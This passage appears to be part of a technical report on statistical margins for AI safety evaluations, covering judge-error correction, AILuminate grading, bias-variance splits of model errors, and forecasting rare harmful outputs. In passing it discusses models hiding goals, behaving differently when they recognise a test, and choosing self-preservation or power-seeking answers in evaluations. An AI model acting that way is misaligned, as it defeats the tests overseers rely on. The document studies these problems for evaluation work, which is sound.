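SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

where n is the number of test answers, and human reviewers have scored m₀ acceptable answers and m₁ failures. In the example, let n be 400, m₀ be 150 and m₁ be 50. The uncorrected standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the corrected one is 2.7. With an unlimited number of test answers it would still be 1.8 points, because the human sample limits the precision. An evaluator who reports a corrected rate with the uncorrected standard error will therefore set too narrow a margin.

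Lee and colleagues suggest scoring about ten answers of each type first, then giving more of the human effort to whichever type contributes more uncertainty. In the example, the acceptable answers contribute more, even though the human sample already contains three times as many of them.

The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle transactions in long conversations, and used a judge that detected roughly a fifth of known failure patterns. In one batch, the judge reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When p is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the detection rate. The paper concludes that without human data, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

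An upper limit is still possible if human data have already established the judge's detection rate. When a judge flags none of 400 answers, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit on the flagged rate is about 0.67%. Dividing by a detection rate of 20% gives a limit of about 3.4% on the true rate. This assumes that the judge would detect failures in the new batch as often as it detected earlier ones, but a judge that missed all 23 may have had a much lower detection rate for that kind of failure.

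Using one correction for several models is risky for the same reason. The difference d − f, known as Youden's J, measures how well a judge tells failures from acceptable answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that J can vary greatly with the model under test. When Mistral Large judged biology answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by J, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes about 2.6 points for Qwen and 11 for Gemma.

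In one of these biology comparisons, applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate model look less accurate, and the interval suggested confidence in that wrong ranking. The maths results were less affected. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. This requires human scores for every new model, which removes much of the saving, but a safety margin based on an old model's correction would have no clear justification.

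### AILuminate's own error band

MLCommons built AILuminate's evaluator as a panel of AI models, some of which it trained for the task on examples labelled by majority vote among three people. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0 of the test in *AILUMINATE* and consider the evaluator's mistakes the test's largest source of error. They calculate an upper limit on a tested model's rate of unsafe answers from the evaluator's false-safe rate, which is how often it accepts unsafe answers, and a lower limit from its false-unsafe rate, which is how often it flags safe ones.

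MLCommons tuned the evaluator to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it often marks safe answers as unsafe. Most of its errors therefore make a model look less safe than it is, which is a cautious bias for a safety test. The resulting error band covers several of AILuminate's five grades.

To earn the highest grade, Excellent, a model must give unsafe answers no more than 0.1% of the time. An evaluator that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would give a perfectly safe model a rate of 1%, ten times the limit. The other grades depend on the model's rate divided by that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the effect of evaluator error, because the same mistakes raise both rates.

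Dividing the model's rate of unsafe answers by the reference system's helps only partly. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and the reference system 4%, so the true ratio is 0.25 and the model should be graded Very Good, the second-highest grade. An evaluator that catches every unsafe answer but flags 4% of safe ones will report about 5.0% and 7.8%. The ratio rises to 0.63, and the model's grade drops to Good. False alarms push every ratio towards 1, so a model much worse than the reference will also look closer to it than it is. Correcting both rates before dividing would avoid this if the evaluator's error rates were the same for both systems.

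### Consistent and inconsistent failures by the model

With a reliable way of scoring answers, an evaluator can ask whether the model's own failures are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did so as part of a research programme at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. For each question they split a model's error into two parts:

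error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The split is simplest for a coding task that the model either passes or fails. If the model passes in a share y of its runs, the right score is 1 and the average score is y. Then

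bias² = (1 − y)²

variance = y × (1 − y)

error = 1 − y

so error-incoherence for that task is simply y. For a group of tasks, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Of the two agents compared earlier, which both fail 10% of the time, the one that always fails the same tasks has an error-incoherence of 0 and the one that can fail on any task has 0.9.

Bias in this sense is defined for each question separately, and it doesn't necessarily make the average score wrong. If an evaluator draws questions at random, consistent failures on some of them contribute to the average's data variance, while the variance in the Hot Mess split corresponds to prediction variance.

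For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly separate bias from variance by comparing probability distributions. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and a normalised geometric mean of the model's predictions, and variance is the average divergence of individual predictions from that mean. Two other ways of separating them gave similar results.

| Task | Standard for a right answer | Samples |
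|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU | Answer key | 30 per question, using ten sets of worked examples with three answers each |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Automated tests of the code | 30 runs per task |
| Model-Written Evals (questions about AI safety, such as self-preservation) | The answer that safety researchers want | 30 per question |
| Imitating an optimisation program | The lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

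The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with further tests on Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On a safety question about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, although the researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

### Reasoning length, model size and repeated answers

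In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues first compared questions grouped by average reasoning length. Because models reason longer about hard questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher among the longer attempts. In their summary of the work, they call the dominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding.

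In the same paper, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget. If long reasoning caused inconsistent answers, a larger budget should have raised it. A simpler explanation for the link between long reasoning and inconsistency is that a model reasons longer on attempts where several answers seem plausible, and its answers also vary on those attempts. The comparison isn't decisive, because the companies don't publish how their reasoning budgets work, and a larger budget may also help a model correct its mistakes.

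Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance in both cases. On hard questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Gemma 3 followed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from the imitation task, in which they trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The networks seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, networks this small, with a single explicit goal, may be a poor guide to large language models.

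The paper also includes an earlier survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about what a small group of people believe, and the survey defined coherence more broadly than the measured ratio does.

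With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, combining answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number combined, as theory predicts, and did not change bias. If half of a model's error is variance, combining ten answers removes nine tenths of that half, so total error falls by 45% and error-incoherence drops from 0.5 to about 0.09.

Combining answers makes the system itself fail less often, unlike running extra tests. An operator could use this reduction to justify a narrower safety margin, but only if the evaluator tests the combined system. Combining also works badly for agents that act in the world, because an operator can't average actions such as deleting a file.

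### What the ratio leaves out

Critics of the paper objected that error-incoherence doesn't show the size of the bias. A model with an error of 10% and an error-incoherence of 0.9 has a consistent part of 1%. A model with an error of 0.5% and an error-incoherence of 0 has a smaller consistent part, 0.5%, even though its errors look more systematic. To set a safety margin, an evaluator needs the sizes of the consistent and random parts, not just the ratio.

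Sohl-Dickstein replied that the ratio was meant to describe the type of error, not the amount. In his view, a model that pursues an unintended goal only occasionally, and not consistently across copies or over time, is much less worrying than one that pursues it steadily. He made an exception for goals that developers accidentally rewarded in training. His reply is reasonable for accidents that operators can detect and reverse, but less reassuring for actions that could cause serious harm even if they happened only once, such as releasing a dangerous design.

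Another objection is that the main finding follows trivially from difficulty, since models make more careless mistakes on harder tasks. The arithmetic doesn't support the strongest form of this objection, because for pass-or-fail tasks with equal success rates, error-incoherence equals the success rate, and making all the tasks harder would lower it. Error-incoherence can rise only if the spread of failures across tasks or attempts changes. Critics also pointed out that, for some questions, long reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than short reasoning can. Comparing attempts at one question doesn't rule this out, and if it happens, the effect comes from the question rather than from a general weakness in the model.

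Critics also objected that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's presentation emphasised the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the settings, and the team revised its summary to describe the relationship as inconsistent. He defended extrapolating from small systems, arguing that measured trends in model error have often continued as models grew, and said he trusts those trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But the trends are in total error, and there is much less evidence that the split between bias and variance can also be extrapolated.

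None of the experiments included a model known to be hiding a goal. Sohl-Dickstein classes a deceptive model as high bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers don't want. That is correct as a definition, but an evaluator can measure the bias only if the behaviour appears in the test. A model might also vary its behaviour for good reason. The best poker strategy includes random bluffing, so a skilled player's choices would score as inconsistent on the ratio.

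Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their method needs a well-defined right answer, so for open-ended safety questions they could measure how much answers varied but not how far they were from the right one. They assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes, although a wrong key would make a correct model look biased. They also assume that training rewarded the intended behaviour on their tasks. Where training rewards something else, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not known whether the results hold for models released in 2026.

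Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, adds that a model's answers can stay consistent while gradually moving away from the truth, for example over a series of updates. Kinne, who founded a venture to detect such drift, argues that the bias-variance split can't detect it. A single test with old reference answers would miss it. But an evaluator who repeated the test after each update, and had people recheck the reference answers, would see bias grow on the questions tested.

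## Whether the random treatment makes margins too wide

Even after an evaluator measures how much each source contributes to the scatter in the results, the width of the margin depends on which sources they count as chance. Counting them all as chance makes some margins too wide and others too narrow.

### What a source of variation adds to the error

Evaluators who treat unexplained variation as random divide its variance by the number of items, because they expect independent errors to cancel. If one source of variation contributes variance σ² to the score on a single item, and the test has n items, the random treatment adds σ²/n to the squared standard error. The correct amount to add depends on how the source behaves.

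| Behaviour of the source | Correct addition to SE² | Effect of adding σ²/n |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from item to item, and the items stand for a wider population | σ²/n | Margin is right |
| Differs from item to item, but only the tested items matter | 0 | Margin is too wide |
| Is the same for every item | σ² | Margin is too narrow |

With 100 items, an evaluator who treats a shared error as independent understates its standard deviation tenfold.

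### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 items and the evaluator runs the model ten times on each. The model fails ten of the items half the time and never fails the other 90, so its average failure rate is 5%. The two parts of the variance are

data variance = 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.05)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0225

prediction variance = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

If only these 100 items matter, the differences between them are fixed, and the only chance is in the runs:

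SE² = 0.025 / (100 × 10) = 0.000025

The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 5% + 1.645 × 0.5, or 5.8%. If the items are a random sample from a wider population, the data variance counts too:

SE² = (0.0225 + 0.025/10) / 100 = 0.00025

The standard error is now 1.6 points and the limit is 7.6%.

So far the scoring has been perfect. Now let a single AI judge score every answer. Some judges are stricter than others, so the measured rate is off by an unknown amount, the judge's *offset*, which has a standard deviation of 2 points. Because the offset is the same for every item, its whole variance counts:

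SE² = 0.00025 + 0.02² = 0.00065

This gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a limit of 9.2%. An evaluator who wrongly treated the offset as independent across items would divide 0.02² by 100, get a total variance of 0.000254, and still report a limit of 7.6%.

| What the evaluator allows for | Standard error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the runs, for these items alone | 0.5 points | 5.8% |
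| Chance in the runs and in the choice of items | 1.6 points | 7.6% |
| Both, plus the judge's offset treated as independent across items | 1.6 points | 7.6% |
| Both, plus the judge's offset treated as shared | 2.5 points | 9.2% |
| Both, plus a worst-case offset of 4 points | 1.6 points, plus 4 | 11.6% |
| The worst single item | Not applicable | 50% |

All these limits come from the same 1,000 runs. If a company had set its threshold at 9%, the model would pass when the evaluator treated the offset as independent and fail when the evaluator treated it as shared.

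### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice between 5.8% and 7.6% depends on which of two quantities the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and its performance on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. NIST published the paper in February as AI 800-3. It uses results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

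Many evaluators calculate standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, calls this the simple average method. The method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, its intervals on GPQA-Diamond were much wider than those from a valid method, because it treats differences in question difficulty as random variation. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

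The overstatement is greatest when a model always gives the same result on the same item. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every repetition of the test gives exactly 50%, so there is no sampling error, but with 100 problems the simple average method would still give a standard error of 5 points. Real results can come close to this. Ye fitted a distribution to published results with 128 runs per problem and estimated the share of problems solved at least a given number of times. For the fixed set of problems, the variance of that share was typically about 6% of what random sampling would imply, which makes the usual standard error about four times too large.

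Some evaluators instead pool every run as if each were a new item. In the worked example, that gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 points, and a limit of 6.1%, which is too high for these items and too low for the population. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors with 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, using two prompts and five runs of each. The pooled intervals were typically about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

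With few runs, though, the narrower interval for a fixed test can be too narrow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the mathematics platform MathArena, runs each model four times per question and keeps the pooled interval because it was better calibrated in simulations than more complex alternatives. Part of the reason may be that, with four runs, putting observed success rates into p(1 − p) gives a prediction variance that averages only three quarters of the true variance. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value about 91% of the time. Multiplying the estimate by 4/3, as Zhou and colleagues' formula does for four runs, removes this bias.

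A safety margin usually concerns future use, which will include requests that were not in the test. The 7.6% limit, which counts differences between items as chance, is then the right one and is not too wide. The 5.8% limit suits narrower questions, such as whether a model meets a rule about a fixed list of requests. An evaluator can also leave out the differences between items when checking whether an update made a model worse on the same test. An evaluator who corrects for the judge's mistakes still has to choose between the limits because, as Fiedler notes, corrected intervals apply to a wider population only if the test items represent it.

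### Known differences between groups of items

A margin for future use can still be too wide if the evaluator knows why some items fail. Suppose the ten failing items in the example are all requests for legal advice, and the company knows that 10% of its users' requests are for legal advice. Suppose too that the model fails half the time on every such request and never on any other. A purely random sample of 100 requests might contain six of them or 14, and the 7.6% limit allows for this variation. An evaluator who always includes exactly ten removes it, so the limit for the whole population drops to 5.8%.

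This is *stratified sampling*, which *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses to test changes to a search engine. The variance of an average comes partly from differences within groups and partly from differences between them, and fixing the number of items from each group removes the part between groups. Pinterest had found stratified sampling impractical with human reviewers, because each narrow group needs enough queries to represent it. Labelling the results with a language model made much larger samples affordable, and the new design reduced the smallest change Pinterest could detect by a factor of about ten.

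The narrower margin depends on local knowledge, as it does with an earthquake site's own effect. If requests for legal advice turn out to be 20% of use, the true failure rate is 10%, well above both limits. The evaluator also has to define the groups by something other than the test results. Grouping the ten failing items together because they failed would remove the variance from the calculation, but nobody would know how common such items are in real use.

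### What mixed models add

For generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*. In such a model, the evaluator writes the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, as a sum:

log-odds of success = overall level + effect of the AI model + effect of the item + effects of combinations

The model is "mixed" because it can contain both fixed and random factors. NIST treats question difficulty as a random effect, so it models each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) use a mixed model for AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They explicitly assume that every random effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero and that the effects are independent of each other.

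The assumed shape gives the evaluator information that would otherwise require more questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simple average or a similar method that uses repeated runs, though the estimates were close. NIST adds that this works when the evaluator has specified the model well, which mixed models provide some ways to check.

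The worked example would fail such a check. Its items fall into two separate groups. A mixed model with the same average and spread between items would predict that roughly 3% of items fail more than half the time, but none do. An evaluator might get a narrower margin from such a model, but it would be hard to defend. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead uses mixtures of Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of items. Its confidence intervals rely on large-sample theory, although the method is meant for small budgets.

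An evaluator can also use mixed models to work out how to narrow a margin. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. Their answers to a given question varied less between runs for the tables than for the arguments, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. More runs would therefore help more with the arguments, and more questions would help more with the tables. NIST also found that the difficulty labels writers gave GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how hard the models found them, so grouping questions by those labels would remove little of the variance.

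The balance also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed budget:

runs = √(prediction variance × cost of an item / (data variance × cost of a run))

In the worked example, ten runs per item would be best if writing an item cost about 90 times as much as running it. On the programming problems, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's intervals by only 14% compared with a single run. These figures are for one benchmark at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures would probably increase the benefit of repetition.

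### Errors that every item shares

Adding items to the worked example would bring the 7.6% limit closer to 5% but would not change the judge's offset. With an unlimited number of items, the correct limit would still be 5% + 1.645 × 2, or 8.3%, while an evaluator who treated the offset as independent would report 5.0%.

The harness around an AI agent can have the same effect. Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks to test whether model rankings would stay the same under different conditions. When they treated each model and its harness as a single system, the ranking's reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ranked the underlying models, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models did better with one harness and some with another. Most of the benchmarks in the main data set used only two harnesses. Under those conditions, even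 an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

A company that will release one model with one harness can treat the harness as fixed. Including differences between harnesses would make its margin too wide. If customers will build their own harnesses, the margin will be too narrow unless it includes those differences.

One evaluation can contain both mistakes. Suppose an evaluator cares only about the 100 items in the example but treats everything as random, and let s be the standard deviation of the judge's offset. The two calculations are

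random treatment: SE² = 0.00025 + s²/100

correct treatment: SE² = 0.000025 + s²

They are equal when s is about 1.5 points. The random treatment makes the margin too wide if the group of judges is more consistent than that, and too narrow if it is less consistent. This break-even value of s is roughly √(data variance / n), so it shrinks as the test grows. With 10,000 items of the same kind it would be 0.15 points, and few evaluators could claim to know a judge's offset that well. Large tests are therefore more likely to have margins that are too narrow, which fits Messing's finding that the usual intervals become less reliable as the number of items rises. If the evaluator cares about the wider population, the differences between items belong in the margin anyway. Any shared error that the evaluator treats as independent makes the margin too narrow.

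Using several judges lowers the limit, but by less if their offsets are correlated. Four judges with unrelated offsets would lower it from 9.2% to 8.1%. If the correlation between their offsets were 0.5, four judges would lower it only to 8.7%, and an unlimited number only to 8.5%.

The evaluator also has to know how large the offsets usually are. If the figure of 2 points came from comparing only three judges, the true value could be anywhere from 1 point to 12, and the correct limit anywhere from 8.1% to 25%. Measuring this judge's own offset is better. Suppose human reviewers find that the judge understates the failure rate by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The evaluator should correct the estimate to 7% and allow only for the uncertainty of the correction, which gives a limit of 9.7%. If the reviewers find that the judge overstates the rate by 2 points, the limit is 5.7%. Both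 intervals are narrower than before, but the model may end up closer to the threshold or further from it.

Grading a model against a reference system, as AILuminate does, removes only part of the judge's error. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models against attempts to get around their safety rules, this removes the errors common to all systems but not those that vary with the length and format of the answers. The judge's error on these tests was well above MLCommons' target, because people and AI models found answers to such attacks much harder to evaluate than answers to ordinary requests.

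### Adding the worst case

An evaluator who distrusts the 2-point figure might assume that the judge misses as many failures as it plausibly could. Adding a worst-case offset of 4 points to the 7.6% limit gives 11.6%, so the model fails a 10% threshold that it would have passed at 9.2%.

If the judge's offset is a random draw with a standard deviation of 2 points, this margin is wider than necessary. The limit of 11.6% is 6.6 points above the estimate, or 2.6 standard errors, so the true rate would exceed it in only about one case in 200 instead of one in 20. The extra caution is easier to justify when one judge scores many models, because the one-in-20 chance of error is an average over all the judges the evaluator might have used. An unusually lenient judge would be lenient with every model, and several unsafe models may pass together. Using a different judge for each model would spread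 the risk but make the results harder to compare.

The worst item's 50% failure rate is the relevant limit only if an attacker chooses the requests. For ordinary users whose requests resemble the test as a whole, 50% is ten times the actual failure rate.

### Where the normal approximation is weak

All the limits in the example except the worst item's use the multiplier 1.645, which assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Among the fixed items, that assumption works well for the ten that fail, because 100 runs with a 50% failure rate give a nearly symmetrical distribution. It works less well for the other 90. They never fail in the example, but an evaluator would know only that they did not fail in 900 runs. Their average failure rate could be as high as 0.33%, which would add about 0.3 points to the overall rate, and they would still produce no failures 5% of the time.

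The approximation is worse for the population. The 7.6% limit depends mostly on the number of failing items in the sample, which is only ten. A sample with five or six failing items would make both the estimate and the standard error too small, so the limit would be too low. Across many samples from such a population, the limit would fall below the true 5% in nearly 10% of samples instead of the intended 5%. Bowyer and colleagues found this weakness in small tests.

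An evaluator who knew that every item fails either half the time or never could apply the Wilson formula to the ten failing items out of 100. This gives an upper limit of 16.0% on the share of items that fail half the time, and therefore 8.0% on the failure rate. The normal formula gives 7.5%. This half-point difference is small compared with the 1.6 points that the judge's offset adds, but it could change the outcome of a close case.

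The offset may not be normally distributed either. Several judges might agree closely while another misses almost everything of a certain kind. The standard deviation would then not describe any of the judges, and a limit of 9.2% would be too high for most of them and too low for the outlier.

### Millions of uses

A small test usually provides little information about extreme results, so an evaluator who extrapolates from it to millions of uses has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution. That shape hardly affects the total number of failures. If a model with a 5% failure rate handles a million unrelated requests, it will fail about 50,000 times, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 500. Uncertainty about the rate matters far more, since a rate at the 7.6% limit would produce 76,000 failures.

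The shape matters when one extreme result could do serious harm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a simple limit on the expected worst of N draws. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves it in a few lines. Let M be the largest of N normal errors, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δM is no larger than the sum of the exponentials of δ times each error. The average of each of those terms is exp(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, gives

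expected M ≤ (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2

The right-hand side is smallest when δ is √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

expected M ≤ σ × √(2 ln N)

For a million draws, this is about 5.3 standard deviations. A more exact formula in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives about 4.9 for independent errors. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) notes that the proof behind the 5.3 figure works for any errors with tails like those of a normal distribution, however they depend on one another. The shape of the tail is therefore the assumption to examine. The following figures are for distributions with the same mean and standard deviation.

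| Distribution of the errors | Expected worst of 100 | Expected worst of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a fixed maximum | 1.7 standard deviations | 1.7 |
| Normal | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Laplace, whose tail shrinks exponentially | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks much more slowly | 3.6 | 81 |

With 100 draws, the largest errors from each distribution are similar enough that an evaluator could easily choose the wrong distribution. With a million draws, a margin of 5.3 standard deviations would be about three times too wide for the uniform distribution and about fifteen times too narrow for Student's t.

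In the worked example, the items' failure rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. An evaluator who assumed a normal tail would expect the worst of a million items to fail at most 84% of the time (5% + 5.26 × 15 points). This is too high, because no item in that population fails more than half the time. But if one item in 10,000 always failed, the standard deviation would still be about 15 points, and 84% would be too low. A sample of 100 items would miss every such item 99% of the time.

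Repeating the same items a million times raises a similar problem. Ye shows that when future attempts far outnumber test runs, the data give a useful lower limit on the share of items that will ever produce a given result, but almost no upper limit. In the example, at least 10% of the items can fail. If the other 90 each had a failure rate of one in 1,000, their 900 runs would still produce no failures 41% of the time. With a million attempts at each item, all 100 would then almost certainly fail at least once. An evaluator can get a narrower range by assuming a formula for how failure rates vary between items, but Ye points out that the narrowing then comes from the formula.

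## What testing can show about rare and concealed behaviour

An evaluator who has seen no failures can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without assuming a formula for the tail. That limit is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it takes an enormous test to show that failures are very rare. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a test that large may not reveal its failures.

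### The limit after a clean test

If a model fails independently with probability p in each run, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 400 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.75%. The Wilson formula, which is an approximation, gives 0.67%. An evaluator needs about three million clean runs to claim that a model fails less than once in a million runs. If one run fails, the limit after n runs rises to 4.7/n, and the same claim requires 4.7 million runs. Some agent tasks cost more than $100 a run, so three million runs of such a task would cost over $300 million.

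After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would still allow three million failures in a billion queries. The number of failures also depends on what the evaluator counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful answers, with broader ones that first add failures to refuse and then also gibberish. The ratio between two models' failure rates changes with the definition.

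To be confident that a system won't fail in future use, an evaluator needs more clean test runs than there will be future uses. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the test, then after n clean runs the chance that the next N will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After a million clean test runs, the chance of another clean million is about 50%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19 million clean test runs. A prior that favoured low failure rates would give better odds, but the evaluator would have to justify it with evidence from outside the test.

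### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test run with no failures is recorded as zero, however close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless answers in a test even though one would produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

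The evaluator can estimate this probability by asking the same query hundreds of times. If the behaviour consists of producing a particular text, it is much cheaper to calculate the probability that the model assigns to that text, which can be tiny and still measurable. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
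3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, in which the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. They support this choice by analogy with the regular way language models improve with training, and by how well it fits. The shape of the tail is still an assumption, and extrapolating from it could give wrong estimates.

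Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10⁸, and the top 0.1% have one of at least one in 10⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2 for the top 0.01% and to 1 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about one time in ten, although a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly not have shown it.

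Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast whether models would give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. In a separate experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from an application's developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere.

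For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of only the top ten. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries that often elicit a dangerous keyword, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
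| Chance of at least one dangerous output, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

The top-ten method was clearly better, but a factor of 50 is a large error for a safety margin. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method also tends to err on the cautious side, underestimating the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

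Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives more favourable figures. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten. For the worst system prompt, the average error was 0.05 on a 0-to-1 probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The full paper reports a much smaller advantage when no prompt in the test has produced the behaviour, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Those are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast.

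The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Developers could approximate that distribution by sampling past conversations or running a small public trial. The assumption will not hold if attackers change their queries after seeing how the model responds, or if customers find new uses for it. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment covers six. They expect the line to continue, but checking this directly would take too many queries to be practical. Because only ten queries determine the slope, an unusual sample could shift a long extrapolation considerably.

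### Making rare failures more common in the test

Several papers from 2026 try to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

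chance of harm = average of [(1 if harmful, 0 if not) × probability under original / probability under unsafe version]

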